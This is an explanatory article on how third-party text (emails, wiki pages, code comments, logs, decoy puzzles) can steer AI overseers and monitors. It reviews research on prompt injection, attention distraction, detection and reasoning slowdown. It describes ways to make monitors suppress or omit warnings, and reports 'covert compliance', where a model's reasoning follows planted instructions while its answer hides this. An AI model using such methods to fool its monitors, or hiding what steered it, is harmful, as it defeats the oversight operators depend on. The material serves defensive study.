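# How third parties can steer what an AI overseer pays attention to

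## What is an AI overseer, and who else can write what it reads?

An AI overseer is an AI model that checks an AI agent's actions or work that someone has submitted. Companies use overseers to approve or block an agent's actions, review changes to software, sort security alerts and score applications. Much of what overseers read comes from third parties, meaning anyone other than the user, the operator and the agent, such as the sender of an email, the owner of a web page or a stranger who proposes a change to some code. A third party who expects an overseer to read a text can word it so that the overseer notices something else or reports less, even though the payment or code under review is unchanged.

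### Agents and their overseers

An agent is a program built around a language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots. The program prompts the model, carries out the step its output calls for, and feeds the result into the next prompt, according to a taxonomy of attacks on machine learning by the US standards agency NIST (2025). The step might be a web search, a file edit or a bank transfer.

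OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, works inside a sandbox, a closed-off environment with limited access to files and the network. When a step needs more access, a second model, the overseer, decides whether to allow it. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026), in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, explain that OpenAI gives this decision to a separate model because the working agent is optimised to finish the task, which creates pressure to treat an approval step as an obstacle. In their snapshot of OpenAI's own use, 720 of 10,000 actions went to the overseer, and it denied seven.

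Anthropic has a similar overseer for its coding agent, Claude Code. In August 2026, it announced in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* that most paid plans would use the overseer by default. Human approval had not worked very well. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, users accepted 93% of the permission prompts they saw and over time stopped looking closely at what they were approving.

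Both products monitor agents. Other overseers judge submissions, review code or screen messages, and most of the experiments on planted text concern these other overseers.

### Why a model can mistake data for instructions

A language model works from its context window, which is all the text it can take into account at one time. The window contains the operator's instructions, the user's request, any web pages or files the software has fetched, and the model's own earlier output. *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) describes this text as one continuous stream of tokens, the word fragments that a model processes. Developers add tags to mark the source of each part, such as the user or a web page, and train the model to give the parts different levels of authority.

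The tags have only a weak effect on whose text a model takes a passage to be. Ye and colleagues trained small classifiers to read this from the model's internal activity, and put an entire conversation about gardening inside the tags for user text. The classifiers still scored passages in the style of the model's own reasoning at 85% as its own reasoning and only 2% as user text. Across 1,000 attempts to make an agent leak data, the success rate rose with this confusion, from 2% where it was lowest to 70% where it was highest. The experiments tested assistants and agents, but overseers run on the same kind of model, so there is little reason to expect them to be immune.

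Older software had a comparable problem and mostly solved it. In an SQL injection, an attacker types a database command into a form that expects data, such as a name. Programmers can prevent this by sending their own commands to the database separately from the data users enter. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a 2025 article from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C argues that no such fix exists for language models, because a model only predicts the next token from the text so far. On this view, training and tagging lower the risk but may never remove it.

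A prompt injection attack gets a model to treat text as an instruction, or as trusted information, when it should treat it only as data. The attacker can be the user, who types the text in (direct prompt injection), or a third party, who leaves it where the model may read it (indirect prompt injection). NIST points out that the victim of an indirect injection is often the user. David C gives the example of a recruiting system that scores CVs, where a candidate hides an instruction in their CV to approve the application. The system is an overseer, and the candidate is the person it is supposed to assess. *Who Is Your Agent Serving?* (2026) describes the general fault as a mismatch of authority, in which text influences a system even though its source has no right to direct it.

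Planted content is the broader term for any text that a third party puts where a model will read it, in order to influence the model. A flattering description or a false statement that someone has already checked the code may be enough, even without an instruction.

### The channels

Some overseers read a third party's text because that text is the thing under review. Others encounter it in the record of an agent's work, and how much of it they see depends heavily on the product's design. OpenAI's *Auto-review* documentation says that the Codex reviewer typically receives the user's messages, the agent's visible updates, its relevant tool calls and the outputs of those tools. A tool output is whatever came back when the agent opened a page or a file, so the reviewer also receives text written by outsiders. Claude Code's overseer receives no tool outputs, because Anthropic regards them as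 the place where hostile content enters. *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome* (Parker, 2025) describes a more restrictive design for Google's browser, in which a critic model receives only metadata about the proposed action.

Withholding text makes overseers less effective, so many are given a lot of it. *Monitoring Monitorability*, a study from OpenAI, found that monitors that saw only an agent's actions performed only moderately well, and that monitors that also saw its reasoning did much better. Even a record with most text removed can contain text from third parties. If an agent copies a file name or a payment reference into a command, the overseer reads it as part of the action.

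Anyone with editing rights can change a shared document, and in a company wiki that can include contractors and guests. *AI Agent Traps*, a 2026 Google DeepMind paper by Franklin, Tomašev and colleagues, describes attackers who upload a poisoned file to a wiki or document store that an agent's software indexes automatically. When a later search brings up the poisoned passage, it enters the agent's record, which the overseer reads. An overseer that looks up company policy in the same store can also retrieve the passage directly.

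Anyone who knows a user's email address can put text in their inbox, and anyone who can send them an invitation can put text in their calendar. *It's a TRAP! Task-Redirecting Agent Persuasion Benchmark for Web Agents* lists calendar invitations as one route for such text. The overseer of an email agent receives an email as a tool output. A phishing filter built on a language model reads the email directly, including any text the sender has hidden from human readers.

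Code repositories contain a lot of prose, including code comments, descriptions of proposed changes, discussion threads, and guidance files for AI tools. On a public project, almost anyone can propose a change, and an AI code reviewer reads the proposal directly. Some of this text is meant to steer the reviewer. OpenAI's *Codex code review in GitHub* tells users to put standing guidance in a file named AGENTS.md and to request a one-off focus in a comment on the proposed change. The standing guidance can, for instance, have the reviewer treat spelling mistakes in documentation as high-priority faults. This is useful, but its safety depends on who can edit the file and whose comments the reviewer follows.

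Programs write logs, but the entries often include text from outsiders. A web server records the address that each visitor asked for, and a login page may record whatever someone typed as a user name, so a person with no account can put a line of text in front of an AI analyst that triages alerts. Logs of AI systems can hold much longer passages. David C suggests that operators consider logging a model's full input and output, which helps them spot attacks but also leaves a complete copy of any planted text in the log.

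Anyone who opens an account can post text on social feeds and review pages, and one person can open several fake accounts. A browsing agent reads this text along with the rest of the page, and an AI moderator reads it as its main job. Parker also lists advertisements and embedded frames, which let someone other than the site's owner place text on an otherwise trustworthy page. Chrome's own attack tests prioritize social media posts and advertisements because they reach so many people.

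### Changing the report and leaving the action alone

Attention steering has a fairly simple definition. Let *a* be the action or object under review, *c* the third-party text that the overseer reads alongside it, and M(*a*, *c*) the overseer's output: its verdict, its score, the step it flags, the summary it writes. Attention steering occurs when

M(*a*, *c*) ≠ M(*a*, *c′*)

for two versions of the text, *c* and *c′*, with *a* the same in both. Language models can answer one prompt in different ways on different runs, so in practice an experimenter has to compare rates over many runs. For a code reviewer, *a* is what the program does and *c* is the wording around it.

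The definition is broad enough to include third-party text that a good overseer should react to, such as a supplier's honest notice of a new bank account. The worrying cases are those where *c* is false or has no bearing on whether *a* does harm.

Hijacking an agent is a different attack, because the planted text changes *a*. *The Window Is in the Reasoning* (2026) reports a banking task in which an agent mistook an injected instruction for a note from the user and redirected a scheduled payment to the attacker's account. Two weak monitors read the first half of the agent's reasoning and gave it the lowest possible suspicion score. Their failure alone is not evidence of steering, because they may have been too weak to spot the problem. To show steering, someone would have to replay the same reasoning and payment with different planted text and find that the score changed.

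The word "attention" can mean three things. One is attention weights, the numbers inside a language model that set how much each earlier piece of text contributes to the next step. Almost any edit to the text changes these weights, so a change in them counts as steering only if the output also changes.

Reasoning effort is the amount of working-out a model does before it answers, and operators limit it. Claude Code's overseer first gives a yes or no, then reasons at length only about the actions that this quick filter flags. In Anthropic's test on 10,000 real tool calls, the reasoning stage cut the share of harmless actions blocked from 8.5% to 0.4%. In a system of this type, text that makes an action look routine could get it past the filter without any reasoning. Planted text can also increase reasoning effort, and NIST lists an attack in which an instruction gives the model a time-consuming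 task to do before it answers.

The remaining sense is the choice of what to report, which covers the facts an overseer mentions out of everything it has read and the items it passes on to a person. NIST notes that researchers have used indirect injection to make AI systems hide particular sources of information from their users.

### An example: the fraudulent invoice

Suppose an agent pays the bills for a small company. It receives an email in the name of a regular supplier, with an invoice that lists a fraudster's bank account. The agent opens last month's invoice for comparison and pays $18,400 into the new account. An overseer reads the record and writes a report for the finance manager. The payment, *a*, has the same amount, destination and time in every row below, and only the text around the invoice, *c*, differs.

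| Text around the invoice | What the overseer reports | What happens next |
|---|---|---|
| A plain covering note | The new account does not match the one on file | The manager calls the bank in time |
| A false assurance that the finance team has confirmed the new account | The payment is routine | Nobody looks into it |
| Wording that makes last month's invoice seem confidential | The agent opened a file it had no need to see | The manager investigates the wrong step |
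| Many pages of intricate, irrelevant contract terms | The accounts do not match, but the warning comes late | The money has gone |
| A description of the change as minor housekeeping | A summary that lists one bill paid and leaves out the new account | The manager has no reason to ask |

Describing the payment as "routine" is suppression, because the overseer labels a harmful item harmless. Leaving the new account out of the summary is omission. The overseer says nothing false, but the manager never learns the one fact that matters. The difference affects how to test for steering. A test that counted every alarm as a success would pass both the overseer that flagged the wrong file and the one that warned too late.

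In a real fraud, the same email might both persuade the agent to pay and influence how the overseer judges the payment. An experimenter can separate these effects by recording the payment once and then showing the overseer that record with different emails in it.

### Where overseers appear in "AI Agent Traps"

Franklin and colleagues offer the broadest classification of planted content so far. They define a trap as content in a web page or other digital resource that someone has engineered to misdirect or exploit a visiting agent. They sort traps into six classes by the part of the system each one targets. No class is specific to overseers, but every class has some bearing on them.

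| Class | Target | Bearing on an overseer |
|---|---|---|
| Content injection | Perception | Text invisible to people reaches any overseer that reads the raw page |
| Semantic manipulation | Reasoning | The closest match: it covers biased framing and the evasion of critic models |
| Cognitive state | Memory and learning | Matters if the overseer consults a poisoned knowledge base |
| Behavioural control | Action | Mostly hijacking, though one variant has the agent launch a reviewer that works from the attacker's instructions |
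| Systemic | Groups of agents | Fake identities can overwhelm a verification process |
| Human-in-the-loop | The human overseer | A compromised agent wears reviewers down or gives them harmless-looking summaries |

The evidence behind these entries is uneven. Franklin and colleagues describe traps that evade critics by presenting a harmful request as a training exercise or a security test. Their evidence for these comes mainly from research into jailbreaks, in which users talk a chatbot out of its own refusals, so no third party is deceiving a separate overseer. Their evidence on framing is more relevant. They cite an experiment in which models evaluated the same text differently when only the author's name changed, which fits the definition of attention steering almost exactly. They also cite a test on 280 web pages in which hidden instructions altered between 15% and 29% of the summaries,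 depending on the model.

The evidence for planted-reviewer attacks is weaker than press coverage suggests. The Decoder's *Google Deepmind study exposes six "traps"* reports that such attacks succeed 58% to 90% of the time. That figure comes from a study in which planted content made a lead agent route work through agents that the user never meant to involve. It does not measure how often a planted reviewer approves bad code. The Decoder also quotes Franklin as saying that every type of trap has a documented proof of concept, but the paper calls the systemic and human-in-the-loop classes more theoretical than the others and describes attacks on a human overseer through a compromised agent as largely unexplored.

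## What does planted text do to attention inside a language model?

Attention weights are shares of a fixed total, so planted text always takes some weight away from the rest of the prompt. It is harder to tell whether that shift explains a wrong verdict. Most of the evidence comes from openly available models doing ordinary assistant or agent tasks, though one study looked at an overseer that grades students' answers.

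### How a model computes attention weights

A language model processes text in layers. Each layer contains several attention heads, which are small units that gather information from the text so far. Qwen2-1.5B, a small model that appears in several of these studies, has 336 of them. For each token it processes, a head goes through three steps:

1. It computes a score for every token up to that point. The score is high when the two tokens match in whatever way that head has learned to pick out.
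2. It converts the scores into weights with a formula called the softmax. If the scores are *s₁* to *sₙ*, the weight on token *i* is exp(*sᵢ*) / [exp(*s₁*) + … + exp(*sₙ*)]. Every weight is positive, and together they sum to one.
3. It multiplies the content of each token by its weight, adds up the results and passes the sum on to the rest of the model.

Suppose an overseer's prompt contains only two tokens, one representing an instruction and the other some evidence. An attention head gives each a score of 2. Since exp(2) is about 7.39, each gets a weight of 7.39 / 14.78, or 0.50. A third party then adds a passage that scores 3, and exp(3) is about 20.09.

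| Text | Score | Weight before | Weight after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction | 2 | 0.50 | 0.21 |
| Evidence | 2 | 0.50 | 0.21 |
| Planted text | 3 | none | 0.58 |

The scores of the instruction and the evidence are the same as before, but their weights have fallen by more than half. The exponential also magnifies small differences, so a token that scores one point higher than another gets about 2.7 times its weight. The number of planted tokens matters too. One planted token with a score of 0 would take only 6% of the total weight, but a hundred of them would take 87%.

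This is one head at one moment. Its attention weights set only the proportions of the mixture, so its output also depends on the content it draws from each token. The model's answer depends on many other heads and components too.

### The distraction effect

The idea that prompt injection works by diverting attention goes back to *Attention Tracker* (Hung, Ko and colleagues, 2024). The paper measured attention from the last token of the prompt, which has the most direct influence on the start of the answer. In Llama 3 8B, certain attention heads put much of their weight on the original instruction when the accompanying data was ordinary, but weight moved from the instruction to the injected command when the data contained one. The paper calls this the distraction effect. Among the several styles of attack it compared, those that succeeded more often drew more attention away from the instruction.

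They then built a detector, also called Attention Tracker, which first has to find the heads that behave this way. GPT-4 wrote 30 random sentences, and the researchers made a second version of each with a simple command to disregard the instruction. For each head, let *A* be the total weight that the last token puts on the instruction. The detector keeps the head if

(μ_normal − *k*σ_normal) − (μ_attack + *k*σ_attack) > 0,

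where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of *A* over the normal or attacked sentences, and *k* is 4. To take invented numbers, a head might average 0.60 on normal sentences with a standard deviation of 0.03, and 0.20 on attacked ones with a standard deviation of 0.04. The formula compares 0.48 with 0.36, so the head passes. If the second standard deviation were 0.08, the comparison would be 0.48 with 0.52, and the head would fail. The rule is strict, and only about 0.3% of Llama 3's heads pass it.

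When new text arrives, the detector averages *A* over the set of chosen heads, *H*:

focus score = (1/|*H*|) × the sum of *A* over the heads in *H*.

If the focus score is below a threshold, the detector rejects the text. This adds almost no computation, because the model computes the attention weights anyway when it reads the prompt.

Hung and colleagues tested Attention Tracker on five models with 1.5 to 9 billion parameters. They report the results as AUROC, the chance that a detector rates a random attack as more suspicious than a random harmless input, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Attention Tracker scored 0.99 to 1.00 on Open-Prompt-Injection, where the attack inserts a second task into the data for the first, and 0.97 to 0.99 on a set of short prompts from the company deepset. The choice of heads made a large difference, as the deepset score was only 0.82 when all of Llama 3's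 heads were included.

As expected, the chosen heads lost focus under attacks like the one used to choose them. More impressively, they also responded to attacks with other wording. But both datasets consist mostly of short texts, and their attacks contain explicit commands.

### What later tests found

Agents read much longer material than this, and the detector does badly on it. Kawasaki and Lee (2026), in *Attention-based Classification for Indirect Prompt Injection*, reran the detector on the same five models. They used the score in its public code, which divides the attention weight on the instruction by the combined weight on the instruction and data. The average AUROC on the deepset prompts was again 0.97. On banking and workplace-chat tasks from AgentDojo, a benchmark that hides attacks in the tool outputs an agent reads, the average fell to 0.57, which is close to guessing.

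Part of the reason is that attention did not always move in the expected direction. On AgentDojo, 41.7% of the heads in Qwen2-1.5B put more weight on the user's instruction under attack, and Attention Tracker's selection rule discards these heads. Kawasaki and Lee built a classifier that can use every head, whether its attention rises or falls. It scored 0.94 after training on AgentDojo examples, but only 0.62 after training on the simple synthetic sentences. The attention weights apparently still contain a trace of the attack, but a detector has to learn what that trace looks like in each setting. The figures are imprecise because there were only 51 AgentDojo samples.

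The link between distraction and successful attacks has held up better. Gupta and Tembey (2026), in *Are You Reading the Right Thing?*, tested Attention Tracker and four other detectors that read a model's internal state, with 2,000 attacks on each of two newer models. Attention Tracker's AUROC was 0.949 and 0.887 for attacks the model obeyed, but only 0.691 and 0.636 for those it did not. PIShield, which is trained to recognise that an injection is present, did better on failed attacks than on successful ones.

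A low focus score therefore seems to be a better sign that an attack is working than that one is present. This could be useful to an overseer's operator, since failed attacks do less harm. But Gupta and Tembey acknowledge that the successful attacks may also have differed from the failed ones in wording, length or type, and they call for causal tests.

### Attention in an automatic grader

Li, Filippov and colleagues (2026) studied an overseer in *Important You should give me full credits!*. A language model grades a student's answer against a teacher's rubric, and the student adds text to the answer to try to raise the mark. Across five models, 56.9% of the attempts raised the score. Li and colleagues then examined the attention weights of one model, Qwen3-4B, averaged over all its layers and heads.

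With an ordinary answer, each sentence of the rubric received between 0.005 and 0.015 of the attention. A planted command lowered this by about 0.001, which is 7% to 20% of what the rubric had and about five times the fall elsewhere in the prompt. The command itself received more attention than the rubric. The average may hide larger shifts in particular heads, given how few heads Attention Tracker needs.

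Li and colleagues also compared three instructions that a teacher could add as a defence.

| Defensive instruction | Position | Attention it received | Fall in attention to the planted command |
|---|---|---|---|
| A statement that the student's text is only data | Before the answer | 0.073 | 54.5% |
| A request to check for manipulation | After the answer | 0.071 | About 28% |
| A final constraint on the grading | After the answer | About 0.090 | About 32% |

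The final constraint received the most attention, yet it reduced attention to the planted command much less than the opening statement did. Li and colleagues attribute this to position and framing. Their explanation fits how these models work, since a token can attend only to what came before it, so a warning placed after the planted text cannot change how the model first processed that text.

"Effective" here refers only to how much attention the planted command kept in the comparison, and a smaller share does not guarantee a fairer grade.

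### Does the shift in attention cause the wrong answer?

A correlation between attention and attack success doesn't show that the attention causes the success. A forceful command might attract attention and separately change the answer. Or earlier layers may already have marked the planted text as something to act on, and later heads attend to it as a result. To distinguish between these explanations, researchers change one quantity inside the model, often by copying its value from a run without the attack, and see whether the answer changes.

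The best evidence that attention can cause a model to change its answer comes from *How LLMs Are Persuaded* (Sun, Kong and colleagues, 2026). The researchers gave models multiple-choice questions along with a passage that argued for a wrong option. In Llama 3, one head had by far the largest influence on the answer, and it copied whichever option it attended to. In cases where the passage had changed the answer, restoring only that head's attention weights from the run without the passage raised the probability of the correct answer by 42 percentage points on average. Restoring the head's entire output raised it by 47 points, so most of this head's effect came from where it attended.

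Sun and colleagues traced the shift to earlier heads that respond to keywords in the persuasive passage and alter how the model represents the options. They found a similar mechanism in four model families. It also appeared when a model had to pick the best of four web documents, one of which contained text urging the model to choose it. That task is close to a judge's job of comparing submissions. However, all these experiments use multiple choice, and an overseer that writes a report might work differently.

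Two other interventions support the same conclusion. *IterInject* (2026) reports that blocking attention to the planted text in the middle-to-late layers of a 27-billion-parameter model reversed 32% of 28 successful attacks on agent tasks, compared with 14% and 11% when it was blocked in other layers. *Efficient but Vulnerable* (2025) examines prompts that batch separate items together, where an instruction planted among the items can affect the answers to the others. The researchers replaced the output of one attention head at a time and found that a few "interference heads" had an unusually large effect. An overseer that triages alerts in batches could have the same weakness.

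Other experiments suggest that attention explains only part of the effect of planted text. In *Where Do LLMs Decide to Break the Rules?*, Wen, Liu and colleagues (2026) attacked models that were playing a customer-service agent. A simple classifier could detect an attack from the first layer onwards. The researchers also replaced the internal state of Qwen3-4B with its average state from runs in which it had resisted. This had little effect in the first half of the network, but at layer 24 of 36 it stopped the model from complying in 90.5% of cases. Replacing only the output of the attention heads at that layer did so in 21.4%.

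Most of the decisive signal had therefore arrived from earlier layers, where attention may well have helped build it. The result shows that a layer where an attack can be detected may be the wrong place to stop it. Yu, Xing and colleagues (2026) found a similar gap in *Readable Before Actionable*. They could read from a model's middle layers whether a passage was an instruction or data, but editing that signal there never changed which tool the model chose. The same edit a few layers later changed the choice in 82% to 98% of cases.

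Training is another way to intervene. In *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack*, Gautam, Shah and colleagues (2026) trained models to keep their attention weights the same whether or not a request was surrounded by misleading text. This made the models more resistant to jailbreaks, but training them to keep other internal states the same worked about as well. The attention method also worsened the problem in a model whose replies came to sound distressed when users kept rejecting its answers.

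A model can also give a wrong answer while still attending to the right text. In *Reasoning Models Confabulate to Defend Injected Beliefs About Their Own Requests* (2026), researchers edited models' internal states directly, without planting any text. The heads that normally copy a name into the answer still attended to the correct name at least as strongly as before the edit. In one of the models, positions with only 6% to 8% of the attention to the true answer accounted for most of the causal effect.

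### Text that contains no command

Hung and colleagues define an attack as an injected instruction that makes the model carry out a different task, and they choose their attention heads using one simple command of that kind. Much of attention steering does not fit this definition. In the fraudulent invoice example, a false assurance that the finance team has confirmed the new account does not change the overseer's task. The overseer still checks the payment, and its heads may attend to its instruction as strongly as before, so the focus score could stay high even though the verdict changes.

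The persuasion experiments provide some evidence for this worry. In them, the harmful shift in attention was from the correct option to the wrong one, and a score that tracks only attention to the instruction might not detect it. This is an inference, because none of these studies ran Attention Tracker on persuasive text that contained no command.

Detectors that read the text itself already have a similar blind spot. In the grading study, a detector called PIGuard caught 94% of the answers that contained familiar kinds of command, but 78% of those that contained many fabricated grading examples. Another detector's rate fell from 96% to 3%.

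Attention weights also do not show whether a text is true, so they cannot be used to tell a false assurance from an honest notice. Many operators could not run such a detector anyway, because companies that rent a closed model usually cannot see its attention weights. Long irrelevant material is a different problem, because it need not contain any instruction to obey or claim to believe. In Kawasaki and Lee's tests, the focus scores of long tool outputs with and without an attack largely overlapped.

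## Can irrelevant material use up an overseer's reasoning?

Irrelevant material can use up some models' reasoning, although a short command often does as much damage as a long puzzle. Such material can make an overseer's verdict wrong, or late and expensive, or bury a harmful item in so much text that the overseer misses it. Researchers have tested this on judges, on overseers that approve agents' actions, and on content moderators. They have also run tests on question answering, coding and images, but those results may not carry over to overseers.

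### How a model ends up working on the wrong problem

A reasoning model writes out its reasoning before it answers, and everything it has written so far affects what it writes next. If an overseer starts on a puzzle that someone has left in an invoice, its context soon contains several pages about the puzzle, and its later reasoning builds on them. The overseer might then assess the payment unaffected, reach a conclusion that the puzzle has influenced, or hit the operator's limit on reasoning before it gets back to the payment.

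In the fraudulent invoice example, the puzzle has made the overseer less accurate if it solves the puzzle and then approves the payment. If it still flags the new bank account, the puzzle has only wasted time and money, though the delay may be enough for the fraud to succeed. Even without a puzzle, length can do harm, since an overseer may never notice a new account number that is one line in four hundred pages of contract terms.

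These effects need different remedies. For example, capping the overseer's reasoning saves money but doesn't make its verdict correct.

### Puzzles in front of a judge

Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Distractor Injection Attacks on Large Reasoning Models*, inserted unrelated problems into the prompts of six reasoning models. Their attacker can add text to the user's part of the prompt but cannot see the operator's instructions or the model's weights. Let *V* be 1 if an output completes the original task and 0 if it does not. An attack succeeds when

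*V*(output without the distractor) = 1 and *V*(output with the distractor) = 0,

so it counts only if the model could do the task in the first place.

The distractors were of five types: competition mathematics, contest programming, logic puzzles, sequences of brackets to complete, and simple arithmetic. Each came with an instruction that served the attacker, such as to give one answer a higher score. The planted text was therefore only partly irrelevant, which affects how to interpret the results.

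One of the tasks was JudgeLM, in which a model compares two answers and the researchers check its verdict against a known label. The table shows the results for the two largest models. The last row averages the results for four styles of plain command with no puzzle attached.

| Text added | Claude 3.7 Sonnet, accuracy | Claude 3.7 Sonnet, tokens | DeepSeek-R1, accuracy | DeepSeek-R1, tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
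| None | 85.0% | 889 | 70.5% | 933 |
| Simple arithmetic | 82.3% | 936 | under 1% | 1,686 |
| Competition mathematics | 83.4% | 976 | 1.2% | 4,917 |
| Contest programming | 81.7% | 1,046 | under 1% | 5,793 |
| Logic puzzle | 79.9% | 1,010 | under 1% | 2,478 |
| Bracket sequence | 82.2% | 962 | under 1% | 1,111 |
| Command with no puzzle | 84.5% | 498 | 2.6% | 519 |

DeepSeek-R1 was presumably following the attached instruction, because a judge that lost its place and guessed would be right much more than 1% of the time. The plain commands support this reading, since they cut R1's accuracy to 2.6% while it used fewer tokens than normal. The bracket sequences also reduced accuracy as much as the programming problems did, with about a fifth of the tokens.

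Zhang and colleagues conclude that a distractor's difficulty is not the main factor, and these figures fit that conclusion. They also suggest that the presence of reasoning tokens is what destabilises a model. This seems doubtful for R1 as a judge, because the command alone had nearly the full effect. The puzzles did add to the effect for Claude, which lost 0.5 points with the plain commands and 1.6 to 5.1 points with the puzzles.

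The four smaller models scored between 54% and 71% without distractors, and 21% or less with every type of distractor. Larger models were not always more robust. On several other tasks, the 4-billion-parameter version of Qwen 3 held up better than the 8-billion version.

Claude did well as a judge, but the logic puzzles cut its accuracy on mathematics problems from 98.0% to 69.2%. No distractor lowered its score by more than three points when it had to choose and call software tools. An operator would therefore have to test a model in the role it will have.

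The distractor's position made a moderate difference. Across the models and tasks, accuracy fell by an average of 60.4% when the distractor came at the end of the prompt, 52.5% in the middle and 48.7% at the start. This is a reason for operators not to put third-party text last, though moving it would clearly not solve the problem.

### Covert compliance

A distracted model does not always produce an answer that looks distracted. Zhang and colleagues sorted the distracted responses into three patterns:

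- **Implicit compliance:** the reasoning goes straight into the planted problem, with no sign that the model has recognised it as foreign to the task.
- **Overt compliance:** the reasoning and the final answer both mention the planted instruction.
- **Covert compliance:** the reasoning follows the planted instruction, but the final answer reads as if it rested only on the original task.

Covert compliance made up 75% of the distracted cases for DeepSeek-R1, 54% for Phi-4-reasoning-mini and 30% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Because these percentages exclude cases in which the model wasn't distracted, covert compliance would account for few of Claude's verdicts if it were the judge.

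The figures are also rough, because another model, Claude Sonnet 4, did the labelling and the cases came from several tasks, not only judging. The word "covert" may suggest more intent than there was, since at least some of the planted instructions told the model not to mention them, and a model trained to write tidy answers might leave out a puzzle anyway.

Whatever its cause, covert compliance is a serious problem for anyone who relies on an overseer's report. In the invoice example, the finance manager would see a verdict and stated reasons that look normal. The overseer's reasoning would show the detour, but many products display only the final answer. An operator who saves the reasoning and reviews samples of it is much more likely to notice the detour.

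### Training a model to ignore distractors

Zhang and colleagues also tried to remove the weakness through training. They added distractors to ordinary prompts, had three models answer them, and kept about 5,100 responses that were correct and undistracted. They trained four small models to imitate these responses (supervised fine-tuning), then used 1,500 pairs of good and bad responses to train them to prefer the good one (direct preference optimisation).

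Here is how the trained models did as judges:

| Model | Under attack, before training | Under attack, after training | No attack, after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3-8B | 5.8% | 57.3% | 69.2% |
| Qwen-3-4B | 3.1% | 32.0% | 71.5% |
| Phi-4-reasoning-mini | 2.4% | 15.2% | 61.0% |
| DeepSeek-Llama-8B | 5.2% | 3.2% | 54.0% |

Qwen-3-8B's gain of more than 51 points is impressive, but it is the best of four very uneven results. After training, an attack still lowered the model's score by about 12 points. Nearly all of the improvement came from the imitation stage, and preference training alone left Qwen-3-8B at 4.2%.

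The test was also fairly easy. It covered three of the five distractor types, all of which had appeared in training, and placed the distractors only in the middle of the prompt, where they do less damage than at the end. Nobody revised the distractors to get past the trained models, as an adaptive attacker would.

### Newer models, and text with no instruction

Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1 date from early 2025 and are several generations old. The results for newer models come from other tasks, so they do not establish whether a current judge would fail in the same way. An advantage of these newer results is that some of the tests used distracting text with no instruction attached.

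In *Are Reasoning Vision-Language Models Robust to Semantic Visual Distractions?*, Sun, Zhan and colleagues (2026) added true but irrelevant details to 506 images and asked the original questions about them. GPT-5's accuracy fell from 81.6% to 78.1%, and the older GPT-4o's fell from 76.7% to 69.2%, which suggests that newer models are less distractible. But when the researchers compared six reasoning models with the models they were built from, the reasoning version lost more accuracy every time. Qwen3-VL-8B lost 4.0 points with reasoning and 1.2 without.

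Irrelevant material seems to do much more harm when it resembles the question. In *Lost in the Noise*, Lee, Jo and colleagues (2026) tested seven models from 2025 on 11 sets of questions, with three types of added material. Gemini 2.5 Pro's average score fell from 77.8 with nothing added to 70.8 with a random document, 62.5 with a random chat history and 48.0 with text written to resemble the question without helping to answer it.

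The averages combine tasks with very different results. With the question-like text, Gemini's score fell from 84.0 to 33.0 on questions that require combining several documents, but only from 87.7 to 83.2 on competition mathematics. An overseer that compares an invoice with earlier records has a task closer to the multi-document questions, although Lee and colleagues did not test overseers.

The headline 80% drop is for the 8-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1, and most of it comes from one tool-use task, where the model's score fell from 10.2 to 0.8. That score has a large effect because the paper combines scores with a harmonic mean, which a single very low score can dominate. A plain average of the model's 11 scores would still have fallen by about 45%.

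Lee and colleagues then grouped the added material by its similarity to the question. As similarity rose, accuracy fell and the models used more reasoning tokens. Longer material did not produce longer reasoning, so length alone does not explain the extra tokens. The likely explanation is that a model has to work out whether similar text is relevant, and sometimes wrongly decides that it is. If so, a plausible but irrelevant account of supplier bank details would be more useful to an attacker than a puzzle.

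Accuracy tended to fall as the models' reasoning grew longer. Better prompts and context-management tools mostly failed to help, and fine-tuning on noisy examples usually made the models worse. The distractor study, by contrast, found gains from fine-tuning, though its tasks and training data were different.

It did help to reward a model during training for identifying the useful source in its reasoning as well as for answering correctly. With question-like distractors, this raised Qwen3-4B's average score from 24.6 to 33.4, compared with 31.5 when the reward depended only on the answer.

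### Decoy tasks that slow a model down

An attacker may want a correct answer that takes a long time. In *OverThink* (2025), Kumar, Roh and colleagues place decoy problems in web pages and files that a reasoning model reads. If *R*(*q*, *z*) is the number of reasoning tokens a model spends on question *q* with outside text *z*, the attacker looks for a version *z\** such that

*R*(*q*, *z\**) ≫ *R*(*q*, *z*)

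while the answer stays about the same. Users are unlikely to complain about a correct answer, so the extra cost can go unnoticed.

The decoys made OpenAI's o1 use 46 times as many reasoning tokens on simple reading questions, with no loss of accuracy, and 13 times as many on questions about current facts. They added about 7,000 tokens in both cases, but the ratio was higher for the reading questions because those normally need so little reasoning. The ratio would be similarly large for an overseer that usually approves an action after a brief check.

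The effects on time and accuracy were not completely separate. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's accuracy on murder mysteries fell from 80% to 66%, although that test had only 50 questions.

A 2026 revision of the paper added newer models. Decoys placed in the files and instructions given to coding agents roughly quadrupled the reasoning of Codex running GPT-5.4. The increase was 1.1 to 2.8 times for Claude Code with Sonnet 4.5 and 10 to 12.7 times for OpenCode with Kimi K2.6. All the resulting programs passed their tests.

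There is little sign that newer models resist the attack better. On the factual questions, GPT-5 and the older o3-mini both used about 560 reasoning tokens without an attack, but under attack GPT-5 used 3,610 and o3-mini 2,180. Claude Fable 5, released in June 2026, used 3,900 under attack, compared with 1,710 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, though part of the difference between the Claude models could be that Fable 5 tends to reason for longer in general.

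None of these experiments involved an overseer. Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Shield to Target*, tested models that approve or block an agent's actions and found that irrelevant problems did little to slow them down. Six earlier slowdown methods, including off-task decoys, lengthened the reasoning of an overseer built on Claude 3.5 Haiku to only 1.11 to 1.20 times its usual length. The overseer mostly inspected the puzzles instead of trying to solve them.

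In the judging experiment, Claude 3.7 Sonnet used at most 1.18 times its normal number of tokens when a puzzle was present, very close to the result for Haiku. DeepSeek-R1 used up to 6.2 times its normal number. Resistance to off-task puzzles therefore seems to depend on the model, and having an oversight task does not ensure it.

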